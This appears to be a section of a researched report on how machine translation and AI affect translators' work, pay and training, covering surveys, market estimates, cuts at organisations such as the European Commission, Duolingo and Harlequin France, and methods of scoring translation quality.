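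Surveys in France have covered translators' fears more than their losses. The SFT (2024) reports that 70% of the members who answered its survey saw post-editing, and by extension AI, as a threat to their business. When the authors' societies SGDL and ADAGP surveyed book translators in 2024, 79% saw software such as DeepL and Google Translate as a threat. These figures measure opinion, so they cannot be added to reports of lost work.

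### Who answers these surveys

The most serious gap in surveys like these is that they miss people who have quit. Suppose 40 of 100 translators are unhappy with their income and 20 of those 40 leave. In the next survey, the unhappy share falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody's income has improved. Girletti and Lefer suspect that this made the Swiss results too favourable, with 60% satisfied with their income compared with 38% in Belgium. They suspect the same problem in ELIS, where the number of freelance respondents fell by 29% between 2024 and 2025.

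Recruiting through professional associations probably also makes the results look better. In surveys, members tend to charge more, or be more satisfied, than non-members. ITI and Quebec's association surveyed only their own members, and the SFT emailed its questionnaire to about 1,600 contacts on its membership database, according to TermCoord, the European Parliament's terminology unit. Around two-thirds of Girletti and Lefer's respondents belonged to an association.

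Other influences make the results look worse. Bowker and Rodrigues point out that freelancers may be more willing than employees to answer a questionnaire about AI because they have more to lose. People who finished their survey in a single day took 37 minutes on average, longer than many people would spend on a subject that didn't worry them. Open surveys make self-selection even easier. Any language professional, company, student or trainer could take part in the 2026 European Language Industry Survey, according to the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation's *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025). In the 2025 edition, 40% of the freelancers came from France, Italy and Hungary.

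For *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2026) distributed a questionnaire in spring 2025 on LinkedIn, through a translators' directory and through international associations. Their respondents had about ten years' experience on average, compared with 22 in the Swiss survey. Of the 358 people who finished the questionnaire, 84 were excluded because they did not use generative AI. From 268 valid answers, Mao and Zheng concluded that relying too heavily on AI, especially for tasks that need expertise, weakens translators' sense of professional identity. The respondents chose to use AI, so the result may understate the effect on translators whose agencies impose it.

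No method of recruiting survey respondents can establish whether AI caused them to lose work. Respondents in Quebec were asked whether they believed they had lost work or clients because of AI tools, but a translator whose client stops writing seldom knows why. The platform studies are better evidence on cause because they compare translators with other freelancers. For rates and conditions, which translators know first-hand, the surveys are better evidence.

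### Would the work otherwise go to raw machine translation?

The main argument for post-editing is that it keeps people in jobs that clients would otherwise give entirely to a machine. If a client can afford €60 for a text but not €100, a translator who insists on €100 gets nothing. By this argument, a post-editor's fee should sometimes be compared with earning nothing from the text, rather than with the higher fee.

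The strength of the argument depends on what clients would have done without post-editing. Suppose translators post-edit 100 texts for €60 each, and each would have cost €100 to translate. They earn €6,000, the same as if 60 clients had paid for translation and 40 had used raw machine output. Post-editing therefore raises translators' total fees only if more than 40% of the texts would otherwise have been left as raw machine output. The threshold is 50% if post-editing pays half the translation rate, and 70% at Čermoch's rates. Translators cannot easily estimate the real share, because clients who choose raw output have no reason to tell them.

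Industry evidence offers some support for the argument. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports on an industry study in which 90–98% of respondents who used machine translation or LLMs did some post-editing. It adds that customers often went back to people after AI working alone had failed. But respondents may have post-edited only a small part of the output, and the study probably left out the companies least likely to need a language supplier. In Quebec, translators gave mixed and often uncertain answers when asked whether clients had come back after a bad experience with AI.

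Marco Trombetti, chief executive of the translation company Translated, told The Next Web that all of his customers who use machine translation on a large scale also spend more on human translation. He sells both, and the pattern does not show that machine translation increases spending on human translation, because companies expanding into new markets may spend more on every kind of translation. In ELIS 2025, half of the language companies reported that AI had directly hurt their business because clients sent out less work or post-editing rates were under pressure.

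Post-editing may protect translators' work only for a time. As machine drafts improve, they become quicker to correct, but clients also become more willing to skip the correction, and O'Connor understands that companies are already doing so. Post-editing would then last longest among clients for whom mistakes are expensive, but those clients also have the best reason to pay for a full translation instead.

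### Corrections as training data

Translators also complain that post-editing helps to improve the systems that compete with them. Every corrected sentence produces a record of the original, the machine output and the translator's correction. The original and the correction can serve as ordinary training data for a translation system, and comparing the machine output with the correction shows developers where the system went wrong. The translator receives one fee, while whoever holds the file can reuse the correction indefinitely.

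Literary translators have the clearest demands. CEATL's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) calls for authorisation, remuneration and transparency. It says that authors must negotiate any transfer of rights for commercial uses such as AI training, under a clause requiring their prior consent. The Society of Authors asks AI developers for much the same. These demands suit book translators, who usually have a contract for a work of their own. A freelancer who corrects an agency's machine output is in a weaker position, because the agency supplied the draft and dictates the terms. As Yamada found with translation memories, few translators claim any right to the resulting data.

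A translator who refuses alone achieves little, because one person's corrections make almost no difference to a system and the agency can send the file to someone else. A workable remedy would have to be collective or contractual, such as an additional fee for reuse or a ban on training with the file. The fee might be small, because LLMs learn mainly from ordinary text, and one agency's corrections probably do more to adapt a system to a client's terminology than to improve the general ability of the largest models.

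Developers also have a reason to care about translators' conditions. Bowker and Rodrigues warn that if skilled people leave, there will be less high-quality data for training future models, which could then perform worse. The risk may be greatest for languages with few written texts, where each professional translation makes up a larger share of the training data. Trombetti expects training and correcting machine translation systems to become new jobs for skilled linguists. They would then be paid explicitly for work that post-editors may now be doing as a by-product.

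## How much translation machines do, and whether the market has grown

The argument for post-editing and the hopeful view of AI both depend on cheaper translation bringing in enough new orders to replace the hours that machines save. It is possible to calculate how many new orders that would take, but harder to establish whether they have arrived, because most market figures come from companies that sell advice to the translation industry.

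### How much more text it would take

The total amount of human work in translation depends on three numbers:

hours of human work = total words × share of words that people handle × hours per word

Raw machine translation lowers the second number and post-editing lowers the third, so the first has to rise enough to make up for both.

樊 reports, from the 2026 edition of an annual report on the Chinese translation industry, that translation companies deliver almost 30% of their tasks by machine alone and post-edit about 40%. Suppose that translators do the remaining 30% from scratch and post-editing takes half as long as translating. A hundred tasks that used to take an hour each would then take 50 hours, 20 for post-editing and 30 for translation. Volume would have to double to keep the same number of people busy.

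Only the 30% and the 40% come from the Chinese report. The halved time is an assumption. The example also assumes that people do the rest unaided, which looks doubtful when 99.1% of Chinese professionals work with machines. Finally, it assumes that all tasks are equally long, although clients probably leave the longest and most repetitive texts to the machine. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results.

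| Assumption changed | Hours left out of 100 | Volume needed to restore them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2.0 times |
| Post-editing is only 9% faster than translating, as in the German–Italian experiment | 67 | 1.5 times |
| Post-editing takes a third of the time | 43 | 2.3 times |
| AI also saves 20% of the time on the remaining tasks | 44 | 2.3 times |
| Machine-only tasks are longer and contain 60% of the words | 29 | 3.5 times |

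All of these figures measure the change from a time when people translated everything from scratch, so the extra volume could have built up over many years. They also cover only the work that passes through translation companies. *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* (余 and 李, 2026) reports that most Chinese buyers have already used AI translation, and that they combine their own staff, AI tools and outside suppliers as needed. People's share of all translation in China must therefore be smaller than the companies' figures suggest.

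New text also has to reach people in the same proportions as the old text, because words that go straight to a machine add no human hours. A sharp fall in the share of text that people translate need not hurt them. If translators handled all of 100 words and now handle the same 100 out of 1,000, their share has dropped to 10%, but they have as much work as before.

### Falling output and rising headcount in China

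The output of China's translation industry fell to 70.12 billion yuan (a little under $10 billion) in 2025, while the number of practitioners grew by 0.9% to 6.867 million. That is about 10,200 yuan each, or roughly $1,400 a year, so few practitioners can be living on income from the industry.

Peng Tianyang says the official output figure leaves out technology companies. 余 and 李 count 2,183 companies whose main business is AI translation, 638 more than a year earlier. Including their sales might turn the fall in output into a rise, but little of that money would reach translators, since most of it presumably pays for software.

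Other findings are mixed. Among buyers, 60.0% named written translation as a main need, and 52.4% needed AI translation. Revenue grew much faster for projects that used machine translation, with or without post-editing, than for purely human ones. 余 and 李 also write that AI is clearly replacing junior posts, and that buyers are more likely than translation companies to expect it to replace people completely.

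### Whether clients order more

Nimdzi (2026), a market research and consulting firm that ranks the 100 largest language companies, reports that some companies are running into a limit on how much translation clients want. This conflicts with the strongest commercial version of the hopeful theory, also described by Nimdzi, that clients will keep their translation budgets and order ten times as much text. Many large businesses have no commercial reason to add languages. A pump maker that sells in twelve countries does not need its manual in forty languages just because translation has become cheap.

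Translators have not seen the growth in work that the theory implies. If volume grew tenfold and post-editing took half as long as translating, people would need to post-edit only a fifth of the words to keep their hours (10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1). With the Chinese mix of work, they would have five times as many hours as before. Instead, Nimdzi found that order volumes fell by more in 2025 than in 2024, and that demand for post-editing fell too, after rising more than demand for any other service the year before.

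Nimdzi also writes that businesses now translate large amounts of content they used to leave untranslated. Both findings can be right if most of the new content is machine-translated and little of it reaches an agency. About half the companies Nimdzi surveyed expected lower revenue in 2026 from clients who were adopting AI, and about a third expected more revenue from clients asking for AI-related services.

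Translators in Sweden report much the same. In a survey by the trade union DIK, 36% said AI had made it harder to get assignments and 46% said it was pushing down pay, according to the Swedish news site Realtid (Colliander, 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*). If demand had grown as much as the theory predicts, assignments should have become easier to find.

### Three estimates of the market

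Three research firms produce most of the market estimates that the translation industry quotes. Their totals differ by tens of billions of dollars, and they disagree on whether the market is growing.

The Slator podcast episode *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market* puts the market at $30.85 billion in 2025, 2.7% less than the year before. Traditional agencies' revenue fell by 5.1%, while that of technology platforms rose by nearly 20%. If those two groups make up the whole market, the platforms had about a tenth of it in 2024, and in 2025 they gained about $0.6 billion while the agencies lost about $1.5 billion. Clients presumably kept part of the difference or spent it on general chatbots.

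Slator's *How Big Is the Translation Industry* gives a market total of $27.03 billion for 2023, after a fall of 3.07%, and the next report gave $31.70 billion. The 17% difference is not a reliable measure of growth, because Slator widened its definition between the two reports to include, among other things, the generation of new text in several languages (Slator, 2025).

Nimdzi estimates the market at $72.6 billion for 2025, up 1.2%, and forecasts $73.4 billion for 2026 and growth of less than 1% a year after that. Its total is so much larger partly because it includes the work of clients' own translators and counts some money twice. When a client pays an agency $1,000 and the agency pays a translator $500, Nimdzi counts $1,500. Nimdzi advises companies to treat only 60% of the total, about $44 billion, as a market they could sell to.

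Nimdzi's own data cast doubt on even the 1.2% growth. The 100 largest companies, with about a fifth of the market, grew by 1.3%, while the smaller ones it surveyed shrank by 1.1%. Weighting the two groups by size gives a fall of about 0.6%, so any growth would have to come from companies outside the survey or from clients' own translation departments. Exchange rates may also have inflated the figure, because the dollar weakened in 2025 and Nimdzi converts everything into dollars. It estimates sales to European clients at $25.5 billion, so a 4% currency gain on those alone would add about $1 billion, more than the whole increase. The forecasts also call for caution, because Nimdzi gives its optimistic figure for 2030 as $86.2 billion on one page and $96.9 billion on another.

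The third firm, CSA Research, is the most pessimistic. Its *Language Services and Technology Industry Faces Revenue Decline* (2024) put the industry at $49.68 billion in 2023, down 4.5% from $52.01 billion, and attributed the drop to inflation, economic instability and generative AI. Its *AI and Global Content Predictions for 2026* (2026) predicts that translation revenue will decline while the amount of content grows, because AI is pushing prices down. Its *Q4 2024 Market Forecasts Remain Steady* (2024) says the firm cannot count spending on language services that never goes through an agency.

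| Firm | Latest estimate | Direction | What else the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slator | $30.85 billion (2025) | Down 2.7% | Consulting, and advice to owners who are selling their companies |
| Nimdzi | $72.6 billion (2025) | Up 1.2% | Consulting to language companies; it also owns an industry conference |
| CSA Research | $49.68 billion (2023) | Down 4.5% | Consulting and data for agencies, their clients, software vendors and investors |

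Slator, Nimdzi and CSA Research all earn money from the industry they measure. Slator's *Market Intelligence on Language Solutions and AI* advertises the firm's work on more than 20 company sales, and an adviser to sellers would rather describe the market as growing. MultiLingual's *Nimdzi Insights* covers Nimdzi's purchase of the LocWorld conference, which depends on agencies being able to afford tickets. Nimdzi's introduction still describes the industry as growing with "no end in sight", a few pages before the forecast of less than 1%. CSA Research's *Professional Capability Journey for Translators* lists investors and technology vendors among the firm's customers.

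These interests could bias the figures either way, since alarming figures also help sell consulting. But Slator reports a decline that is bad for its own business, which makes that figure more believable. Even the growth Nimdzi reports is below inflation in most rich countries, so none of the three firms has found a growing market in real terms.

### How revenue can rise while translators earn less

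TransPerfect, the largest company on Nimdzi's list, announced that its revenue grew 7% to $1.32 billion in 2025 and that traditional language services made up less than half of it for the first time (announcement reproduced in golingo's *TransPerfect 公司 2025 年收入增长 7%,语言服务收入占比降至 50% 以下*, 2026). The rest came from businesses such as legal services, call centres and software for clinical trials, so its revenue could have grown even if translation had shrunk.

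Interpreting has a similar effect on the totals. It provides about a third of the revenue of Nimdzi's 100 largest companies, and Nimdzi considers it the strongest part of the industry. Agencies also sell data for training and testing AI models, often by giving new tasks to freelancers they already know. Slator's *Data-for-AI as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* (2026) estimates that market at about $9.3 billion in 2026, growing by 18% a year. Some translators will earn money from this work, though much of it doesn't involve translation.

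Agencies can also protect their own income at translators' expense. Some clients expect AI to cut their costs by as much as 75%, according to Nimdzi. To cope with inflation and economic pressure, 57.4% of the companies it surveyed planned to use more machine translation, and 25.9% planned to ask their suppliers, who include freelance translators, for lower rates.

A hypothetical agency illustrates how these changes combine. In the first year, it sells a million words of human translation at $0.20 a word and pays its translators $0.10 a word. In the second year, it sells two million words, half of them post-edited machine translation at $0.12 a word and half raw machine output at $0.04, and it takes on $60,000 of AI data work.

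| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Words delivered | 1 million | 2 million |
| Revenue from translation | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| Revenue from data work | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total revenue | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Fees to translators | $100,000 | $60,000 |

The second-year fees are based on an assumed rate of $0.06 a word for post-editing, in line with the pay gap in Belgium. Volume has doubled and revenue is up 10%, but translators' combined earnings are down 40%.

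### A trillion words a month

Free software translates far larger volumes. According to Yao, people translate about a trillion words a month with Google Translate, Google's search engine and its camera tools. Google gave the same round figure eight months earlier in *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025), so the published figures don't show any recent growth. Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026) puts the total, including other companies, at trillions of words a month and notes that Reddit, X and WhatsApp now have translation built in.

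A translator who does 2,500 words a day, 20 days a month, translates 50,000 words a month. Google's volume alone would take 20 million such translators. At $0.10 a word, their work would cost $1.2 trillion a year, more than 16 times Nimdzi's estimate for the entire language industry. Clients never had that much money to spend, so translators cannot have lost the great majority of these words to machines.

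What people translate supports this. The most common phrase is "Thank you", followed closely by phrases such as "How are you?" and "I love you", and about a third of people who use Google Translate on a phone are learning or practising a language. But a list of common phrases makes machine translation look more trivial than it is, because it counts requests rather than words. One person pasting in a 10,000-word manual adds as many words as 5,000 people translating "Thank you".

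Translators could lose substantial income even if most machine-translated text is trivial. If people would otherwise have paid a human translator $0.10 a word for just 1% of the words Google translates, the lost fees would come to $12 billion a year, more than a third of the entire market as Slator measures it. Nobody has measured the real percentage, but it is probably above zero, given that translator jobs grew more slowly in the American cities where people used Google Translate more.

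Sales figures for machine translation are no better as a guide to how much translation machines do. Colliander, citing the BBC, gives an estimate of $1.4 billion for direct sales in 2025, excluding general AI subscriptions. DeepL, the German translation software company, accounts for $197 million of that, if Nimdzi's estimate of its revenue is right. The total is less than 5% of Slator's estimate of the market and about 2% of Nimdzi's, but machines look like a minor competitor by this measure because they are cheap. A company that replaces $100,000 of human translation with a $2,000 subscription adds $2,000 to machine translation sales and takes $100,000 from translators and agencies.

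Businesses have a large amount of text that falls between chat messages and legal contracts, which they might or might not have paid to translate. John Zimmerman, who founded the Swiss non-profit Open Knowledge Association, told the BBC that unedited AI translation is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. Companies have probably always left many internal documents untranslated, so using AI for these takes little work from translators. Product lists are different, because a shop that wanted foreign customers had to get them translated somehow.

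Zimmerman's organisation is an example of the new demand that optimists predict. It pays translators to produce Wikipedia articles with the help of AI, and has published more than 10,000, most of which would probably not exist if they had to be translated at full human prices. In a study of 119 of them, the work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours an article. If the others took as long, the project has created some 90,000 hours of paid work, enough to employ about 50 translators full time for a year.

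## Organisations that have cut translators, and courses that have closed

Some organisations have said publicly that they now use fewer translators, and unions and translators' associations have revealed cuts at others. In the best-documented cases, the employer has confirmed both the cut and the reason for it. The weakest cases depend on one person's account. In a few cases attributed to AI, the employer gave a different reason.

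### The European Commission

EU law has to exist in 24 languages, so the European Commission keeps a large translation department. The 2013 figures below come from Politico Europe's *Who killed the EU's translators?* (2023), and the later ones from the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) and *Key figures for 2025* (2026). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
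|---|---|---|---|
| Pages translated | about 2 million | 2.34 million | 2.50 million |
| Staff | about 2,450 | 1,944 | 1,895 |
| Share outsourced | 26% | 30% | 36% |
| Pages translated in-house | 1.48 million | 1.64 million | 1.60 million |
| Pages outsourced | 0.52 million | 0.70 million | 0.90 million |

The department's staff fell by more than a fifth in twelve years, while the amount of text grew by a quarter. It shrank by hiring less, recruiting 112 translators in 2013 and 59 in 2022. Young translators complained to Politico Europe that retirements outnumbered new posts.

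According to Politico Europe, machines replaced hundreds of translators. The Commission brought in a new translation engine in 2013 and a neural one in 2017, and in-house output rose from about 600 pages per staff member in 2013 to about 840 in 2024. Some of that gain may have come from staff working harder, since a union leader told Politico Europe that burnout had risen with the workload. The average did not rise in 2025, when in-house output fell slightly and contractors took on the extra pages. That is surprising if LLMs were making staff much faster, although staff also edited 43% more pages that year and had more contractors' translations to check.

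The Commission is an odd example of displacement, because it outsources about 70% more pages than it did in 2013. It does not say whether the contractors translate those pages or post-edit them. Politico Europe puts the outsourcing budget at €12.6 million in 2012 and €20.4 million in 2022. That is roughly €23 or €24 a page in both years, so spending per page has fallen after inflation.

The clearest loss of human work is in text for the public. Politico Europe's *EU gives more power to AI translation machines* (June 2023) reported that the Commission would publish machine translations of press releases with no human check, to save journalists time and to cover more languages. External communication and web content fell from 19% of the department's pages in 2024 to 15% in 2025, according to the European Commission. That is a drop from about 445,000 pages to 375,000, although the total rose.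 The drop may reflect politics more than technology, since the Commission's priorities determine the workload, but it is also consistent with web text moving to eTranslation, the Commission's own machine translation system.

In *The Art of Translation reduced to Data*, an undated essay on freelancing for the EU's contractors, Tadhg Mac Eoghain writes that a Spanish freelancer told him many of her colleagues had received curt emails saying that eTranslation had replaced them and that the decision was final. The account is second-hand and includes no numbers.

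### Other EU bodies

The Translation Centre in Luxembourg serves EU agencies and is funded by their fees. According to Paperjam, a Luxembourg magazine, it produced 491,728 pages in 2024 and its revenue fell by almost 14%. Paperjam puts the drop in pages at 19%, but the Centre's *Key figures 2023* gives 547,737 pages for 2023, which makes the drop about 10%.

The Centre's clients cut the work they sent it. Some agencies are legally obliged to use the Centre, but others have turned to cheaper freelancers or to their own tools, and only the switch to tools replaces people with machines. The Centre responded by leaving posts empty and sending less work to freelancers. One translator told Paperjam that a team of eight or nine was down to three or four. Staff said they used to translate about eight pages a day and now do well over ten, and still have to check the AI's output for invented content.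 The Centre replied that it recruits according to its workload and that its staff and outside resources fully cover the work.

Of these cases, this one also comes closest to a reversal. Paperjam looked at the Centre's vacancies page several times and found no openings, but Slator's undated article *DG TRAD and EU Translation Centre Are Hiring* reports that the Centre and the European Parliament's translation service are both recruiting linguists and language technology specialists. The Parliament wants proofreaders and language editors in 12 languages, some on temporary contracts, so part of the hiring is for checking.

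*LING Restructuring* (2026), a protest by the staff union Union Syndicale, reports that the Council of the EU's translation service will remove 46 posts, two from each of 23 language units, and move 12 of them to a mobile team. All 46 are support posts rather than translators' jobs. The Council's reason is that a tool will automate document formatting, but the union objects that the tool doesn't work yet.

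### The Irish translator

An Irish-language translator told CNN in January 2026 that he had lost about 70% of his income as his EU work dried up. Mac Eoghain, who is probably the same man writing under the Irish form of his name, describes in his essay how such a loss can happen. One agency told him that all the German-to-Irish work for a large client would become post-editing, at half the pay. He refused, and now turns down all post-editing on principle.

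It is surprising for an Irish-language translator to run out of EU work, because Irish became a full official language of the EU in 2022, with a backlog of documents to translate. Officials were still looking for Irish translators and interpreters in March 2026, according to *EU Comes Calling for Irish Speakers as Demand Surges* (2026), published by Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking areas. Slator reports that the Commission's main outsourcing contract, which began in March 2024, provides for 30,000 pages a year from English into Irish.

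Both accounts can be true. The Commission gave the English-to-Irish work in that contract to two providers, both in Galway (Slator names them), so a freelancer's income depends on their decisions. If they switch to post-editing, the Commission still orders the same number of pages, but the freelancer loses half the fee, or all of it if he refuses the work. The 30,000 pages are also an estimate. Across all languages, the contract provides for just over a million pages a year, and in 2025 the Commission outsourced about 900,000.

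### The International Monetary Fund

The steepest reported cut is at the IMF. According to CNN, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the fund had gone from about 200 translators and interpreters to about 50 because of technology.

The figure is hard to check. The Free Press Journal's *A Tsunami Is Hitting Labour Market With AI* (2026) covers her remarks at Davos about jobs that AI enhances or replaces, but does not give the staff numbers. In an interview recorded at the same meeting and published by the World Economic Forum (2026), she did not mention the translators, and said that the fear of AI shrinking employment "so far is not proven by data". This does not contradict her figure, because she was talking about whole economies, where 150 jobs would not show up.

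Georgieva is in a position to know how many translators she employs, but she was also arguing that AI is transforming work, and a round "200 to 50" suits that argument. She gave no starting year, so the fall could have taken three years or fifteen. It is also unclear how many of the 150 were interpreters, or how many retired, were dismissed or went on to do the same work as freelancers. The possible move to freelancing matters most, because the Commission's figures show that a department can lose staff while the organisation buys more translation from outside.

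### Duolingo

Duolingo is one of the few companies to acknowledge that AI played a part in a cut. In January 2024 a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "offboarded" about 10% of its contractors and that "part of that could be attributed to AI", according to The Star's *Duolingo cuts 10% of contractors as it uses more AI* (2024). The Washington Post's *Duolingo cuts workers as it relies more on AI* (2024) cites former contractors who said there were several waves of cuts in 2023, including one in the summer and one in December, and that writers as well as translators were cut.

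A former Duolingo contractor wrote on Reddit, in a post that Slator reported, that two of the four translators on one team had left. Those who stayed became "content curators" who check what the AI has produced. The company told Capelouto (2024), in *Duolingo cuts contractors as it further embraces AI*, that people would still review the output. Campaign Asia's *Duolingo offboards translation contractors; Workers allege AI replacement* quotes it giving another reason for the cuts, that it had improved the way it creates content and needed fewer people. If AI was one of those improvements, this is not much of an alternative explanation.

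In April 2025 Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced an "AI-first" strategy in a staff memo, which he had to explain after a backlash. That August he said that full-time staff were safe and that the number of contractors would rise and fall with the company's needs, as Fortune (2025) reports. By then Duolingo had begun to build a single base course and use AI to adapt it for speakers of many other languages. The company took 12 years to make its first 100 courses, then used the new method to make more than 100 in less than a year. Von Ahn's claim that cheaper translation creates more demand was correct for Duolingo, but AI did most of the extra translating.

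### Harlequin in France

In November 2025 the romance publisher Harlequin began phoning its French translators to say their current contracts would be their last. ATLF (2025), the French literary translators' association, announced this on 15 December with En chair et en os, a collective that campaigns against machine translation. They said several dozen people had received the call, and that an outside agency, Fluent Planet, would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to post-edit them. The association knew of no French publisher that had done this on a large scale before.

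ATLF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) describes how the association checked the story. After one translator came forward, it appealed for others, and their accounts agreed that Harlequin had stopped using its regular translators for at least two series, Azur and Black Rose. Some had worked for Harlequin for decades. Fluent Planet offered them post-editing at a third of the translation rate. A translator who post-edited 36% faster than they translated, as in the experiment with the Catalan novel, would earn about 45% of their old daily pay.

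Harlequin's owner, HarperCollins France, confirmed that Fluent Planet would translate the Azur series with the help of AI tools, according to the trade magazine Livres Hebdo, as quoted in Teach Me Tonight's *Harlequin France and AI Translation* (2025). A few weeks later the company gave Publishers Weekly (2026) a milder account, saying that it was "conducting tests" with an agency whose experienced translators use AI for part of their work, and that no series had been translated by machine alone. This does not contradict the association, whose complaint was about post-editing. The company has not confirmed the number of translators or the rate.

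The publisher also cited years of falling sales for Harlequin's French series and its wish to keep the price of an Azur novel at €4.99. Falling sales may be why Harlequin looked for savings, but it made them by giving the translators' work to software, so this is still displacement.

French book translators count as authors, so they have no unemployment insurance, and a publisher can end a twenty-year collaboration without notice or severance pay. ATLF calls the episode an invisible layoff plan. If Harlequin had employed the translators, it would have had to announce the cut itself.

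### Books that Amazon translates

Publishers Weekly mentions similar announcements by other publishers, including the British company Taylor & Francis, and start-ups that offer machine translation of older titles. Amazon's Kindle Translate, launched in November 2025, works on a far larger scale. It lets self-published authors translate their e-books for free between English and, since June 2026, five other languages. Amazon (2025) says that software checks each translation, that authors may publish without previewing it, and that the shop labels translated books. Thousands of authors have used the service, and readers have read "millions of pages".

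If the figure means five million pages and a novel has 300, people have read the equivalent of about 17,000 novels, an average of fewer than six readings for each of the 3,000 titles. A human translation of an 80,000-word novel at $0.10 a word costs $8,000, which almost none of these books could earn back. Historically, fewer than 5% of the titles on Amazon's American site have been available in more than one language, so most of the translations probably don't replace human work.

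One author Amazon quotes says she can now offer languages she couldn't afford before. She also says the service beats "past translation services", so she had apparently bought some. The bigger danger for literary translators is that readers get used to books translated this way and publishers notice.

### Courses that have closed

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, trained translators and conference interpreters for decades. In August 2025 its owner, Middlebury College in Vermont, decided to end all the institute's residential graduate programmes by the summer of 2027. 樊 reports that the news shocked people in the language field and that many people in China mainly blamed AI.

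The college's president called the closure "absolutely a financial decision", according to Valley News, which also reports that enrolment fell steeply after the pandemic. The institute accounted for $8.7 million of a $14.1 million deficit, according to *College to close MIIS by June 2027* (2025) in the student newspaper, The Middlebury Campus. Monterey County Now cites a faculty motion from May 2025 that put the cost of past losses and current deficits at more than $25 million a year.

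AI may have put off some applicants, but Slator's *Middlebury University to Phase Out Graduate Programs in Monterey* traces the institute's trouble back more than 15 years, long before ChatGPT. The decision also covers every residential graduate programme, including those unrelated to languages. The closure may not be complete, since Middlebury has agreed to sell the campus to Soka University of America, which plans to continue some graduate programmes there from autumn 2027. It has not said whether translation will be one of them.

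The link to AI is more direct at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, whose Senate voted on 12 May 2026 to close the Department of Translation and Interpreting Studies, founded in 1972. According to Israel Hayom's *AI won* (2026), the staff had tried to reverse falling enrolment by reforming the curriculum, but "the accelerated effects of artificial intelligence" overtook them. The newspaper does not attribute the quotation. Globes (2026), an Israeli business daily, also ties the closure to AI and expects other professions to follow. Current master's and doctoral students will finish in other departments, and the university is considering a new research track.

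Bar-Ilan University's *About the department* describes the department as the only one in Israel with master's, doctoral and professional certificate programmes in translation and interpreting. Its closure will reduce the supply of trained translators and interpreters whether or not demand has fallen. Course closures are also poor evidence of how much work translators have, because students choose courses based on the job market they expect years later, and headlines about AI can reduce enrolment even while graduates are still finding jobs.

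### How strong each case is

The table separates two things that reports tend to merge, whether the cut happened and whether AI caused it.

| Case | Evidence of the cut | Evidence that AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Duolingo | Strong: the company and former contractors agree | Strong for part of the cut |
| Harlequin France | Strong for the change of method; only the translators' side gives numbers | Strong, with falling sales as the motive |
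| European Commission | Strong: official figures over twelve years | Moderate: outsourcing grew too |
| EU Translation Centre | Moderate: official page counts, and staff accounts of unfilled posts | Moderate: some clients went to cheaper freelancers |
| IMF | Moderate: one statement by its head | Moderate: the same statement, without details |
| Irish translator | One man's account | Moderate for him; says little about Irish translation generally |
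| Bar-Ilan University | Strong | Moderate: unnamed sources, and enrolment was already falling |
| Middlebury Institute | Strong | Weak: the college gives financial reasons |

The Council's support posts and Amazon's service are missing because neither is a documented cut in translators' work.

### What the list leaves out

A rate cannot be calculated from these eight cases, because nobody has a list of all the organisations that use translators. They are also not a random sample, since they come from organisations that journalists follow, or whose workers have a union or an association to speak for them.

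Cuts are also more newsworthy than hiring. If the Commission's recruitment declined steadily from 112 a year to 59, it hired about 850 translators in the decade when its department shrank by 450. Politico Europe's headline was about the reduction. A company that tries raw machine translation, gets complaints and goes back to its old agency has no reason to announce either decision. That may be why none of the organisations above has publicly returned to human translators, although Slator reports that some agencies' customers have gone back to them.

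The Commission has lost about 555 staff since 2013 and the IMF about 150, and Harlequin dropped several dozen translators. Together that is well under a thousand people, a small fraction of the 28,000 American jobs that Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimate were never created. If their estimate is anywhere near right, nearly all the displacement happened in organisations that nobody has written about, mostly through clients not placing orders. Harlequin's cuts would also be unknown if one of the translators had not come forward.

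## Where machine translation matches professionals and where it fails

An organisation can cut its translators whether or not machines translate as well as they do. In researchers' tests, how well machines compare with professionals depends on the language, the kind of text and who does the judging. In the largest human-judged comparison of 2025, at least one machine translation system beat the professional translation in nine of fifteen language pairs. A year later, translations that people had written from scratch came out ahead again, though apparently by a small margin.

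### How researchers score a translation

Automatic scores cost almost nothing to produce. BLEU, the best-known older one, counts how many short runs of words a machine's version shares with a human translation, called the reference, so a sentence that expresses the same meaning in different words scores badly. Newer programs such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings, and some of them need no reference.

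Developers can train a translation system to score well with automatic scoring programs. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest in which systems translate the same unseen texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. In Icelandic they gave it 63.2 out of 100, against 87.5 for the human translation. Its developers had trained it to score well with two automatic scoring programs, which may explain the gap between its automatic and human rankings.

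Even without such training, the programs can mislead. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX to choose among translations from seven families of models for the 2026 contest. MetricX rated Google's TranslateGemma best, but human judges gave its selected translations an average of 54.1, compared with 79.0 for those from GPT-5.5.

The conference's main method of human evaluation is Error Span Annotation (ESA). An annotator reads the original beside the translation, highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. In a more detailed method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators also sort each error into a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and a formula adds up the penalties. Under the usual weights, a minor error subtracts one point and a major error subtracts five, so a score of −1.9 is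 equivalent to slightly fewer than two minor errors per passage.

In blind preference tests, readers choose between two translations without being told which one a machine produced. Their choices can reflect rhythm and voice, which error counts tend to miss. But readers who don't know the original language cannot notice a mistranslation that reads well.

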